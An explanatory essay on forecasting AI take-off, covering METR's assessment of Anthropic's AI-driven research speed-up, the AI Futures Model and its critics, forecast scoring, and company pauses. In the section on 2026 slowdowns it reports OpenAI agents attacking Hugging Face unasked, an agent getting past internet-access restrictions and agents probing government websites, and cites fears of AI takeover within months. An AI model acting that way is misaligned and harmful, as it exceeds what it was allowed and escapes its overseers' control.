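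Another way of estimating the middle term gives a more cautious answer. If better AI is equivalent to more AI researchers, the response of effort to capability equals γ, the trade-off between quality and quantity, multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. A 2023 study implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, running AI would have to take up more than half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be enough. Companies don't publish this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, but cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

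None of these versions includes the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and data. Adding that loop would make self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach, though the loop is slower because companies have to raise money and build data centres.

### Whether METR's data change the answer

A doubled pace doesn't by itself show that the loop has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's staff and compute were growing too. Crossing the threshold depends on how much research effort rises with each point of capability, and METR has not published that.

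The staff polls, taken at face value, allow a rough check. At 15% a point, a 12-fold gain corresponds to about 18 points. The loop would pass the test for the period since Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if Anthropic's best internal model were less than 18 points ahead of that model, which means less than two points ahead of Opus 4.8. It is probably further ahead than that. The more recent rise from six times to 12 times as productive would pass if the newest model were no more than about five points ahead of Mythos 5, which is possible. So even the most generous evidence doesn't overturn the longer-run result, but it can't rule out that the loop has recently become strong enough to pass.

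METR's figures also weaken one input to the calculation, the return to research. Dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort gives this return only when progress is steady. If progress has doubled in speed since October 2025, estimates from 2024 may no longer apply. Both growth rates have probably risen, but nobody knows which has risen faster. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns during an acceleration as future work.

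Anthropic's use of AI is perhaps better evidence of where the loop stands. According to Infobae, Anthropic researchers told METR that AI mostly assists people and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress, although there are signs that they will soon matter more. As long as people do an essential part of the work, their number and speed limit how far the loop can accelerate.

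### Narrow and broad capabilities

Both the AECI and METR's conclusion concern well-specified tasks, on which AI may progress faster than on other work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine AI's effect on the economy. Only narrow capabilities have to improve for the feedback loop to run. AI could become much better at optimising code, solving mathematical problems and tuning training runs while barely improving at work whose results are slow or difficult to judge. A take-off might then show up in benchmark scores but hardly at all in economic output.

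The acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them a hundred times as efficient. The other still uses as much as before, so the total falls only by about half, and further work on the improved process saves almost nothing. Some processes also have hard limits. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. A 52-fold improvement on a coding test may therefore be a poor guide to the gains possible on code that Anthropic's engineers have spent years tuning.

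Narrow progress might still spread to other areas. A system that only optimises benchmarks could discover a much more efficient way for models to learn from a few examples, which would help with everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, but they have not measured how much of it spreads.

### Tests that run out

The tests used to measure AI progress are also becoming too easy. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its updated set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. In August, Anthropic gave the same reason for trusting its own tests less. Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score stops rising even if the model keeps improving, so a chart of scores can show progress slowing when it is not.

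Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on the time horizons METR can measure, but METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person. Timing several people on a month-long task is slow and expensive, and a newer model may be out before the results are ready. Few pieces of work that long are self-contained enough to set as a test. Projects that long also usually depend on colleagues, changing goals and other people's judgement, which automatic scoring handles badly.

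Companies could replace some of the missing tests with records they already keep. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These records would show changes in the feedback loop without the need for harder tests, but they are similar to the information Anthropic asked METR to leave out. On 20 November 2026, two weeks after its assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that AI capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

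## How take-off forecasts are built and how they have fared

Forecasters turn measurements like METR's into dates by extending a trend, simulating the research process, surveying experts or pooling a crowd's predictions. Every method holds something constant that a self-improvement loop might change. The most detailed take-off model did badly in an early test in November 2026, which compared it with new evidence about Anthropic.

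### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation assumes that the causes of past progress will keep working in the same way. The forecaster does not need a theory of those causes but has to choose a curve, and curves that fit the past equally well can soon diverge. Epoch AI compared candidate curves by how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer. A forecaster who had fitted a straight line to the years before those models would have expected too little progress.

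Forecasters also have to decide whether a recent change will last. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and the new. The new rate continued, so many of his forecasts were too low.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues more broadly against relying on extrapolation alone. He thinks it works well for tasks that AI already does passably, but badly for tasks that AI can't yet do. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do includes neither programming nor mathematics. Nobody was tracking AI's abilities in those areas, so there was no known trend to extrapolate.

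Erdil mainly argues against the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu based this estimate on the share of work exposed to language models (about 20%), the share of exposed tasks that would be worth automating (23%) and the likely saving on each. Erdil accepts the estimate as reasonable for improved versions of existing language models, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks that AI could not do at all at the time.

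For those tasks Erdil reasons from the human brain, which shows that an efficient learning algorithm exists. Finding one as good should take at most 10^45 operations, his upper limit on the useful computation in evolution. Developers had used perhaps 10^30 by 2025. If every power of ten in between is equally likely to be enough, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. The estimate depends largely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and the argument doesn't cover how fast take-off would be.

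Extrapolation can also overestimate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of the real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tidy tasks a program can score. His data show that trends in test scores can't be used to measure trends in research work, though the data include little, if anything, from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

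### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained that a relation estimated under one set of rules may not hold under another, so even one that has held for decades may fail just when someone relies on it. Economists call this the Lucas critique. For example, past data seemed to show that countries with higher inflation had lower unemployment, and a government might conclude that it could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. But workers and firms would come to expect the higher inflation and adjust wages and prices to it, and the relation would disappear.

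Lucas was concerned with people who change their behaviour when policy changes. Forecasters face a similar problem when AI takes over research from people. Estimates of the returns to research, r, and of how much effort researchers waste by duplicating one another's work both come from decades in which people did the research. A thousand copies of one model might duplicate far more work than a thousand people would, or far less, and forecasters can't tell which from human data.

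Some relations should survive the change better than others. For example, the compute that a given training method needs does not depend on who discovered the method. Lucas proposed building models from such stable quantities. But the important quantity for take-off is how much research a better AI adds, and this depends on the system doing the research.

A parameter can also be wrong even when the regime doesn't change. Scott Alexander's review of two earlier models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, is quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. According to the review, both models were fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing power, but they assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would improve 3.7-fold at the assumed rate and 243-fold at the actual one. Cotra's figure came mainly from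 one paper about progress on a single image-recognition task.

### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario. He and his co-authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates, by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of happening, were somewhat later.

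In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timeline model behind the scenario. The main target was an option in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take:

time = 10T × (1 − 0.9^n)

However many doublings a task requires, the total time never exceeds 10T. If T is five months and superhuman coding is ten doublings away, it arrives in 33 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, superhuman coding would be twenty doublings away but would still arrive in 44 months. The date therefore depends mostly on the shape of the curve and little on the measured starting point. titotal argued that the evidence for this shape was weak, and that the model's curves, extended backwards, fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly.

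Eli Lifland, who had led the work on timelines, acknowledged and corrected several errors but defended the general shape of the curve. A system that can do any task a person can do, however long, has in effect an unlimited time horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. This is a good reason to expect doublings to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that they have already begun to, or that 10% is the right amount. The AI Futures Project later conceded much of the point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists disagreement over the shape among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, since different shapes lead to vastly different dates.

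### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, replaced the earlier models. It has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until it reaches the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. At that point the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. AI gains research taste and so gets more from each experiment. This stage leads to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).
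3. An intelligence explosion may follow, depending on whether AI's research ability improves fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas.

Progress through the stages depends on effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the software. Each author gives a range of plausible values for every uncertain input. The computer draws one value from each range, simulates the coming years, and repeats this many times. The forecast is the spread of the results. The equations that connect the inputs stay the same in every run.

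This model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the previous model's. A major reason was its lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in April, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

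In August, they added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI company revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simple version, uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival in May 2028.

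The present uplift is in dispute. Kokotajlo treated METR's experimental figure of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and a survey of Anthropic staff gave 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and 4 moves it to September 2027.

| Median date for the Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
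| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Their ranges are wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after April 2030, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070. All three ways of estimating the distance to the milestone gave similar dates, which the authors took as mildly encouraging. The agreement is less reassuring because all three estimates fed into the same equations for how AI affects the pace of research.

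### The November miss

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded to METR's assessment of Anthropic five days after it appeared. They calculated that AI was multiplying the company's pace of progress by 1.7, a level reached about five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

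They kept the model and its input ranges but discarded every simulated path that did not match the new estimate. Fewer than 4% of the paths in Kokotajlo's version reached 1.7 by November. In the paths they kept, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

The date is so early because AI in those paths already has good research taste, which is the main way the model can produce a large acceleration in 2026. In the median surviving path, AI's taste matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026. METR's published findings don't establish this; it results from the model having few other ways to produce the speed-up. If the true cause is something the equations leave out, such as unusually fruitful work on one training method, filtering will still select paths with high research taste, and the forecast SAR date will still be early.

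When the authors also required an acceleration of about 1.2 in May, the forecasts moved later. A single figure for November determines how far AI has come but not how fast it is progressing. Many paths that reach 1.7 in November were close to 1 in the spring and climbing steeply, so they reach SAR within months. A path that was already at 1.2 in May has climbed more slowly and takes longer to reach SAR. Even this path is fast, since the extra speed due to AI rises from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months.

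The trend rests on only two figures, both uncertain. Its slope would change considerably if the true figure for May were 1.1 or 1.3. Both figures also describe a period when people still did much of the research. Filtering can correct the model's account of the present, but the surviving paths still project the future using inputs chosen from human-era evidence, so the Lucas critique still applies to them.

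Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but they call this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates concerns coding by AI close to the Automated Coder milestone, where the 2025 model made more cautious assumptions than its predecessor. If AI that automates most coding already speeds up research a good deal, that caution was misplaced, and the earlier model was more accurate on this point despite its other faults.

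### Simpler extrapolations

The same post includes several forecasts of SAR that use less machinery.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of their own productivity | The doubling time | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The recent trend in the shares | Late 2027 |
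| Extra research speed per ECI point | The rate at which the extra speed is growing | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | A software-driven explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered for November only | The model's equations and ranges | February 2027 |

The later date for research taste comes from allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. The earlier date for ECI points comes from assuming that AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago, so that all of the speed-up has happened since.

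The first three methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates are too late if the feedback loop is strengthening. The staff reports may lead to dates that are too early, because employees probably overstate how much AI helps them. Davidson's model assumes an explosion, so it can't provide evidence that one will happen.

Most of the six dates fall in 2027, but they aren't independent. Nearly all the methods depend on data from Anthropic, and several depend on METR's estimate. If Anthropic's recent scores overstate its progress, most of the dates are too early.

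In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts much of the evidence but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to it had appeared by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. Lifland's median for SAR had moved from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of a single assessment of one company.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

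Surveys and forecasting platforms rely on many people's judgement instead of an explicit model. Forecasters can then use evidence that no equation covers, but readers can't see what each forecaster holds constant. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition can shift survey estimates by ten to fifteen years.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023. The median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey held the year before. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, was 2116.

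The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, LEAP, whose members include AI experts and superforecasters. In a June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Metaculus defines AGI by lists of specific tests. Its weaker version has to hold a convincing conversation, do well on school mathematics and a language puzzle, and learn an old video game, while its stronger version also has to assemble a model car.

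| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would choose AI over the best human researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the weaker set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes the stronger set, including the model car | October 2032 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
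| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. An AI could replace a company's researchers while doing poorly in some other profession, so a forecaster could consistently accept both the first date and the fourth if they were closer together. Someone who expects a fast take-off after SAR can't easily defend a 23-year wait for AI that does every office job well. Sarma and colleagues also find large disagreements between people in the same organisation who use the same definition and data.

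None of these dates measures take-off speed. The four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates isn't a reliable estimate of it either, because the stronger test includes a robotics task that may be hard for unrelated reasons, and because the difference between two medians generally isn't the median of the difference. A forecaster interested in speed has to ask about it directly. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, examined AI-driven acceleration itself and noted that significant disagreement remained despite progress in measuring AI's research abilities.

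The panel's shorter-range forecasts of AI capability have mostly been too low. According to Todd, a member since August 2025, most members expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but the score had reached 94% by September. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts did better, and heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have little visible effect on employment or economic output by now.

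These results are a reason not to treat the panel's date of 2050 as a neutral default. They are weaker evidence about take-off, because benchmark scores can rise quickly even if AI research is not speeding up.

### What one large miss shows

An event with a 4% probability should happen about one time in 25, so the November result could be bad luck. The model could also be wrong, or the quantity may be impossible to forecast well.

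Whether the miss reflects bad luck or a bad model depends on what other models would have predicted. Suppose an observer was 80% confident in August that the AI Futures Model was sound, and that a rival model would have given a 40% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7. If the acceleration really happened, the observer's confidence should fall to 29%, because the rival would have given that outcome a higher probability.

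Nobody knows for certain that the event happened. The 1.7 is derived from other estimates, and the low end of METR's range would put AI's share at a factor of only about 1.2. If there is a 10% chance of seeing an estimate of 1.7 even when the true acceleration is lower, the observer's confidence falls only to 54%.

Other forecasters made the same error. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Since these forecasters used different methods and missed in the same direction, the error is unlikely to come from one model's equations alone. They probably relied on some of the same evidence or were similarly cautious in interpreting it.

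Mowshowitz thinks the result was foreseeable. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, and six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. He sees the November revisions as corrections of an earlier failure to update. If he is right, anyone who gave enough weight to the companies' statements could have forecast the result at least a short time ahead. But companies have an interest in appearing to advance quickly, and outsiders had no way to check their claims.

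The revisions give his view some support. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to earlier dates. But it had pushed them back by years the previous December, so the sequence doesn't show a long-standing bias.

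The evidence most strongly suggests that the model underestimated how much AI helps before it can do everything. It also shows that the published ranges were too narrow for a quantity that outsiders could hardly measure, though not that take-off is impossible to forecast. Wider ranges would have made the outcome less surprising, but they would have been less useful for planning.

### Scoring take-off forecasts fairly

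Forecasters should be scored on the forecasts they actually made. Critics often treat *AI 2027* as a prediction that superintelligence would arrive in 2027, although its authors' medians were later. Mowshowitz points out in *AI #194* that even for a well-calibrated forecaster, half of all events come later than the median. If superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, the AI Futures Project should therefore lose some credibility, but not all of it.

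If forecasters publish probabilities, readers can calculate the penalty for a wrong forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 40%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.16, where lower is better. If it does, the scores are reversed. A single outcome can't show which forecaster is more skilful, since either result is quite likely under both forecasts.

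More questions help only if the answers are partly independent. Revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons all tend to rise when AI progress is fast, so ten forecasts that were too low may reflect a single mistake about the underlying trend. The result also depends on the choice of average, so unless scorers fix the weights before they see the results, people can pick the figure that best supports their view of the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By August, the AI Futures Project's figure was 70–90%.

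Forecasters also need to agree on who will judge take-off forecasts. It is hard to judge a forecast by whether a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI, because the company may never face that choice and few outsiders could say which it would prefer. Forecasters could instead commit to a range for AI-attributable acceleration every three months, naming a measurement method and an outside body to apply it. This would give them several results before SAR arrived. METR has shown that such a body can gain access to a company's records, but as long as most of the decisive evidence stays secret, forecasters who are judged wrong will be unable to check the result.

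## How people and companies react to take-off forecasts

Forecasting take-off partly means predicting how people will respond, because companies decide when to train new models and governments can stop them. A forecast may prevent the take-off it predicts if it alarms enough people, or bring it closer if it attracts investors or frightens rivals. In 2026, however, the clearest pause followed security incidents, and the published forecasts mainly prompted calls for a pause.

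### A forecast that triggers a pause

Suppose the chance of a take-off next year is 80%, but a published forecast of 50% or more would trigger a pause that cuts it to 10%. No published forecast would then be correct, because a forecast of 60% would lower the chance to 10%, and a forecast of 40% would prompt no action and leave it at 80%.

Now suppose that the chance of a pause rises smoothly and always equals the forecast, so a forecast of 30% leads to a 30% chance of a pause. If the forecast is p, the true chance of take-off is:

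true chance = 0.1p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.7p

This equals p when p is 0.8 ÷ 1.7, or about 47%, so 47% is a fixed-point forecast. But the forecast is of little use to a government deciding whether to pause, because it averages a future with an 80% chance of take-off and one with a 10% chance.

Forecasters can avoid the problem by giving two conditional forecasts, such as an 80% chance of take-off without a pause and a 10% chance with one. Neither number depends on how likely a pause is, so both can stay correct whatever readers decide. Anyone who wants an overall figure can combine them with their own estimate of the chance of a pause. If that chance is 25%, the overall chance of take-off is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 80%, or 62.5%.

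Publishing one forecast that assumes a pause and another that assumes none works only if the forecasts affect take-off solely by changing whether a pause happens. If the 80% forecast for no pause persuades investors to pay for more data centres, the chance without a pause might rise to 85%, and the published figure would be too low. Conditional forecasts are also harder to check because only one condition can come about, so if there is a pause, nobody will find out whether the 80% figure was right.

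### When the condition goes missing

Leading take-off forecasts are already conditional. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They left this condition out of their post's title, which says that the intelligence explosion looks set to happen in 2027 after all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, also left it out when he shared the post, and Mother Jones quoted his version.

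The post argues that people can still change the outcome it forecasts, but the forecast seems to describe something inevitable when its condition is left out. The post calls a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent" and describes an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement as the ideal. Its authors hope the condition will fail, in which case the headline may be false even though the forecast was not wrong.

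Dropping the condition also makes forecasts hard to compare. Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project. He attaches no condition to the figure, though he also says that timelines will be longer if laboratories or governments slow development. Someone who gives SAR a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and who thinks a slowdown is 25% likely, would put the overall chance at 47.5%. They could agree with a forecast that SAR is likely without a slowdown and still say that it probably won't happen.

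The word "substantial" is also vague. If one company delays a training run by six weeks and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters could say that the condition failed, and their critics could dispute this. The forecasters could avoid this dispute by naming a threshold in advance, such as a halt of at least three months at two of the three leading companies.

### Two opposite reactions

People react differently to the same forecast depending on what they fear. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI will see an early date as a reason to pause, while someone more worried that a rival country will reach take-off first may see it as a reason to hurry.

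In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he wants AI progress to slow down but calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first. Lifland and colleagues also worry about China, but they think it could probably steal the training recipe for a SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model's weights, in which case hurrying would not secure a lead.

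A company can speed up its rivals even if it wants everyone to be careful. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to raise safety standards across the industry when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, other companies race too. A forecast of early take-off could strengthen this effect by making a lead of a few months seem more valuable.

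There is less direct evidence that forecasts speed up take-off, perhaps because companies announce delays but rarely say that a forecast made them hurry. Companies kept releasing models after METR's assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Mowshowitz mentions OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon in *AI #196*, a round-up from late November. Those releases don't show that companies were racing in response to the assessment, since developers usually start work on a model months before they release it.

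Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when news spread that it had delayed its next large training run, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss. But index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause.

### What prompted the slowdowns of 2026

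METR's assessment and the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published five days later came too late to have caused anything that happened before November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower AI progress | AI-driven acceleration and the Hugging Face attack |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
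| By 26 October | Anthropic delays its next large training run | Protection of model weights against theft |
| 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait before new models help to improve later ones | Preventing full recursive self-improvement |

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

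Both reasons relied partly on forecasts. Amodei accepted that the attack itself did little damage, but he feared that a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This forecast made the agents' behaviour seem urgent. He also argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones.

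Others had called for a slower pace before him. His essay links the phrase "pacing the frontier" to an open letter of the same name, though he doesn't list the letter among his reasons. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

Amodei had also seen evidence that was not public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in the private version of its August risk report, estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. An outside forecaster who looks only for reactions to published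 forecasts will miss reactions to private ones like these.

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest cases of a company reacting to incidents rather than forecasts. Axios reported in August that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that had got past restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. OpenAI later said that the September pause had hurt it competitively, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

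Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says its steps are similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, outside experts who would have the same kind of access as employees. The accord is hard to see as an attempt to delay take-off, particularly because Trump had rejected the call for a slowdown.

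METR's published assessment can't have caused Anthropic's training delay. The delay was widely reported on 30 November, more than three weeks after the assessment, but Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October already mentioned a delay of more than a month. METR may still have influenced the decision, since it had been working inside the company since August. Amodei put the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted it, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

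Outsiders can't confirm the length of the delay because Anthropic never published the original start date. Tech Trenches still believes the company moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A six-week delay is also short compared with the spread of more than a year between the SAR dates in the AI Futures Project's post.

METR's assessment changed forecasts, which led to calls for action. In the weeks after the assessment appeared, Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, called for a pause, speaking in a personal capacity. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. No company had stopped training in response by early December.

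### How much a waiting period would slow the loop

Anthropic's 14-day wait is a clear example of a company acting on a take-off forecast. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, distinguishes AI that assists researchers from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people. He says AI can't yet do this but may be able to soon.

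Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait much longer than 14 days, initially 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his example, six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months.

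Even those totals hold only if each wait delays all progress. Older models and human researchers can keep working during a wait, so the true delay would be shorter. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety research.

A rule requiring a 14-day wait for each generation would prevent a vertical asymptote, because Ord's condition for one is that infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. But 26 such generations would fit into a year, so growth could still be extremely fast. The rule would also have to bind every company, since a rival that ignored it could continue without waiting.

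### Evidence that could speed up rivals

A company may want to withhold the evidence behind a forecast because publishing it could speed up take-off. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's original assessment of about 100 pages. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says that helping rivals go faster would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also calls the redacted information commercially sensitive.

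The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable. If a new training method explained much of the acceleration, rivals could copy it within weeks of reading about it, and the forecast would help cause the fast progress it described. However, a company that cared only about profit would make the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell from them which reason mattered more.

Despite the redactions, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions. These may be enough to persuade rival developers to give AI a larger share of their research, even if they have to work out the methods themselves.

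Outsiders can't check the forecast. METR itself objected that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thinks the report "is missing too much". It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is alarmed by the findings, as saying the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

Some critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while METR depends on the company for access. METR disclosed that one co-author had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Under METR's updated policy, a researcher in that position would have to withdraw. The offer matters more than usual because readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how much to trust the people who did, though it doesn't show that the findings are biased.

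The missing evidence would be the most useful to forecasters, because a forecast for 2027 depends on what caused the acceleration and whether it will last.

OpenAI has been more open about its progress. Mother Jones reports that research OpenAI published in November contained richer data than METR's public report and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI also published commercially sensitive figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested it as one of the industry's shared measures. The two companies may be progressing at different speeds. But a company whose research has barely accelerated also has less to hide, so public evidence could come mainly from the slower companies and make the industry seem slower than it is.

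Some checking is possible without full publication. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they protect. A second group could read the complete report under the same secrecy rules and say whether it agrees. Readers would then no longer depend on one organisation's judgement, and rivals would learn nothing about the methods. Amodei's proposed law would require audits by government agencies or licensed outsiders, which could serve the same purpose.

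### The comparison with central banks

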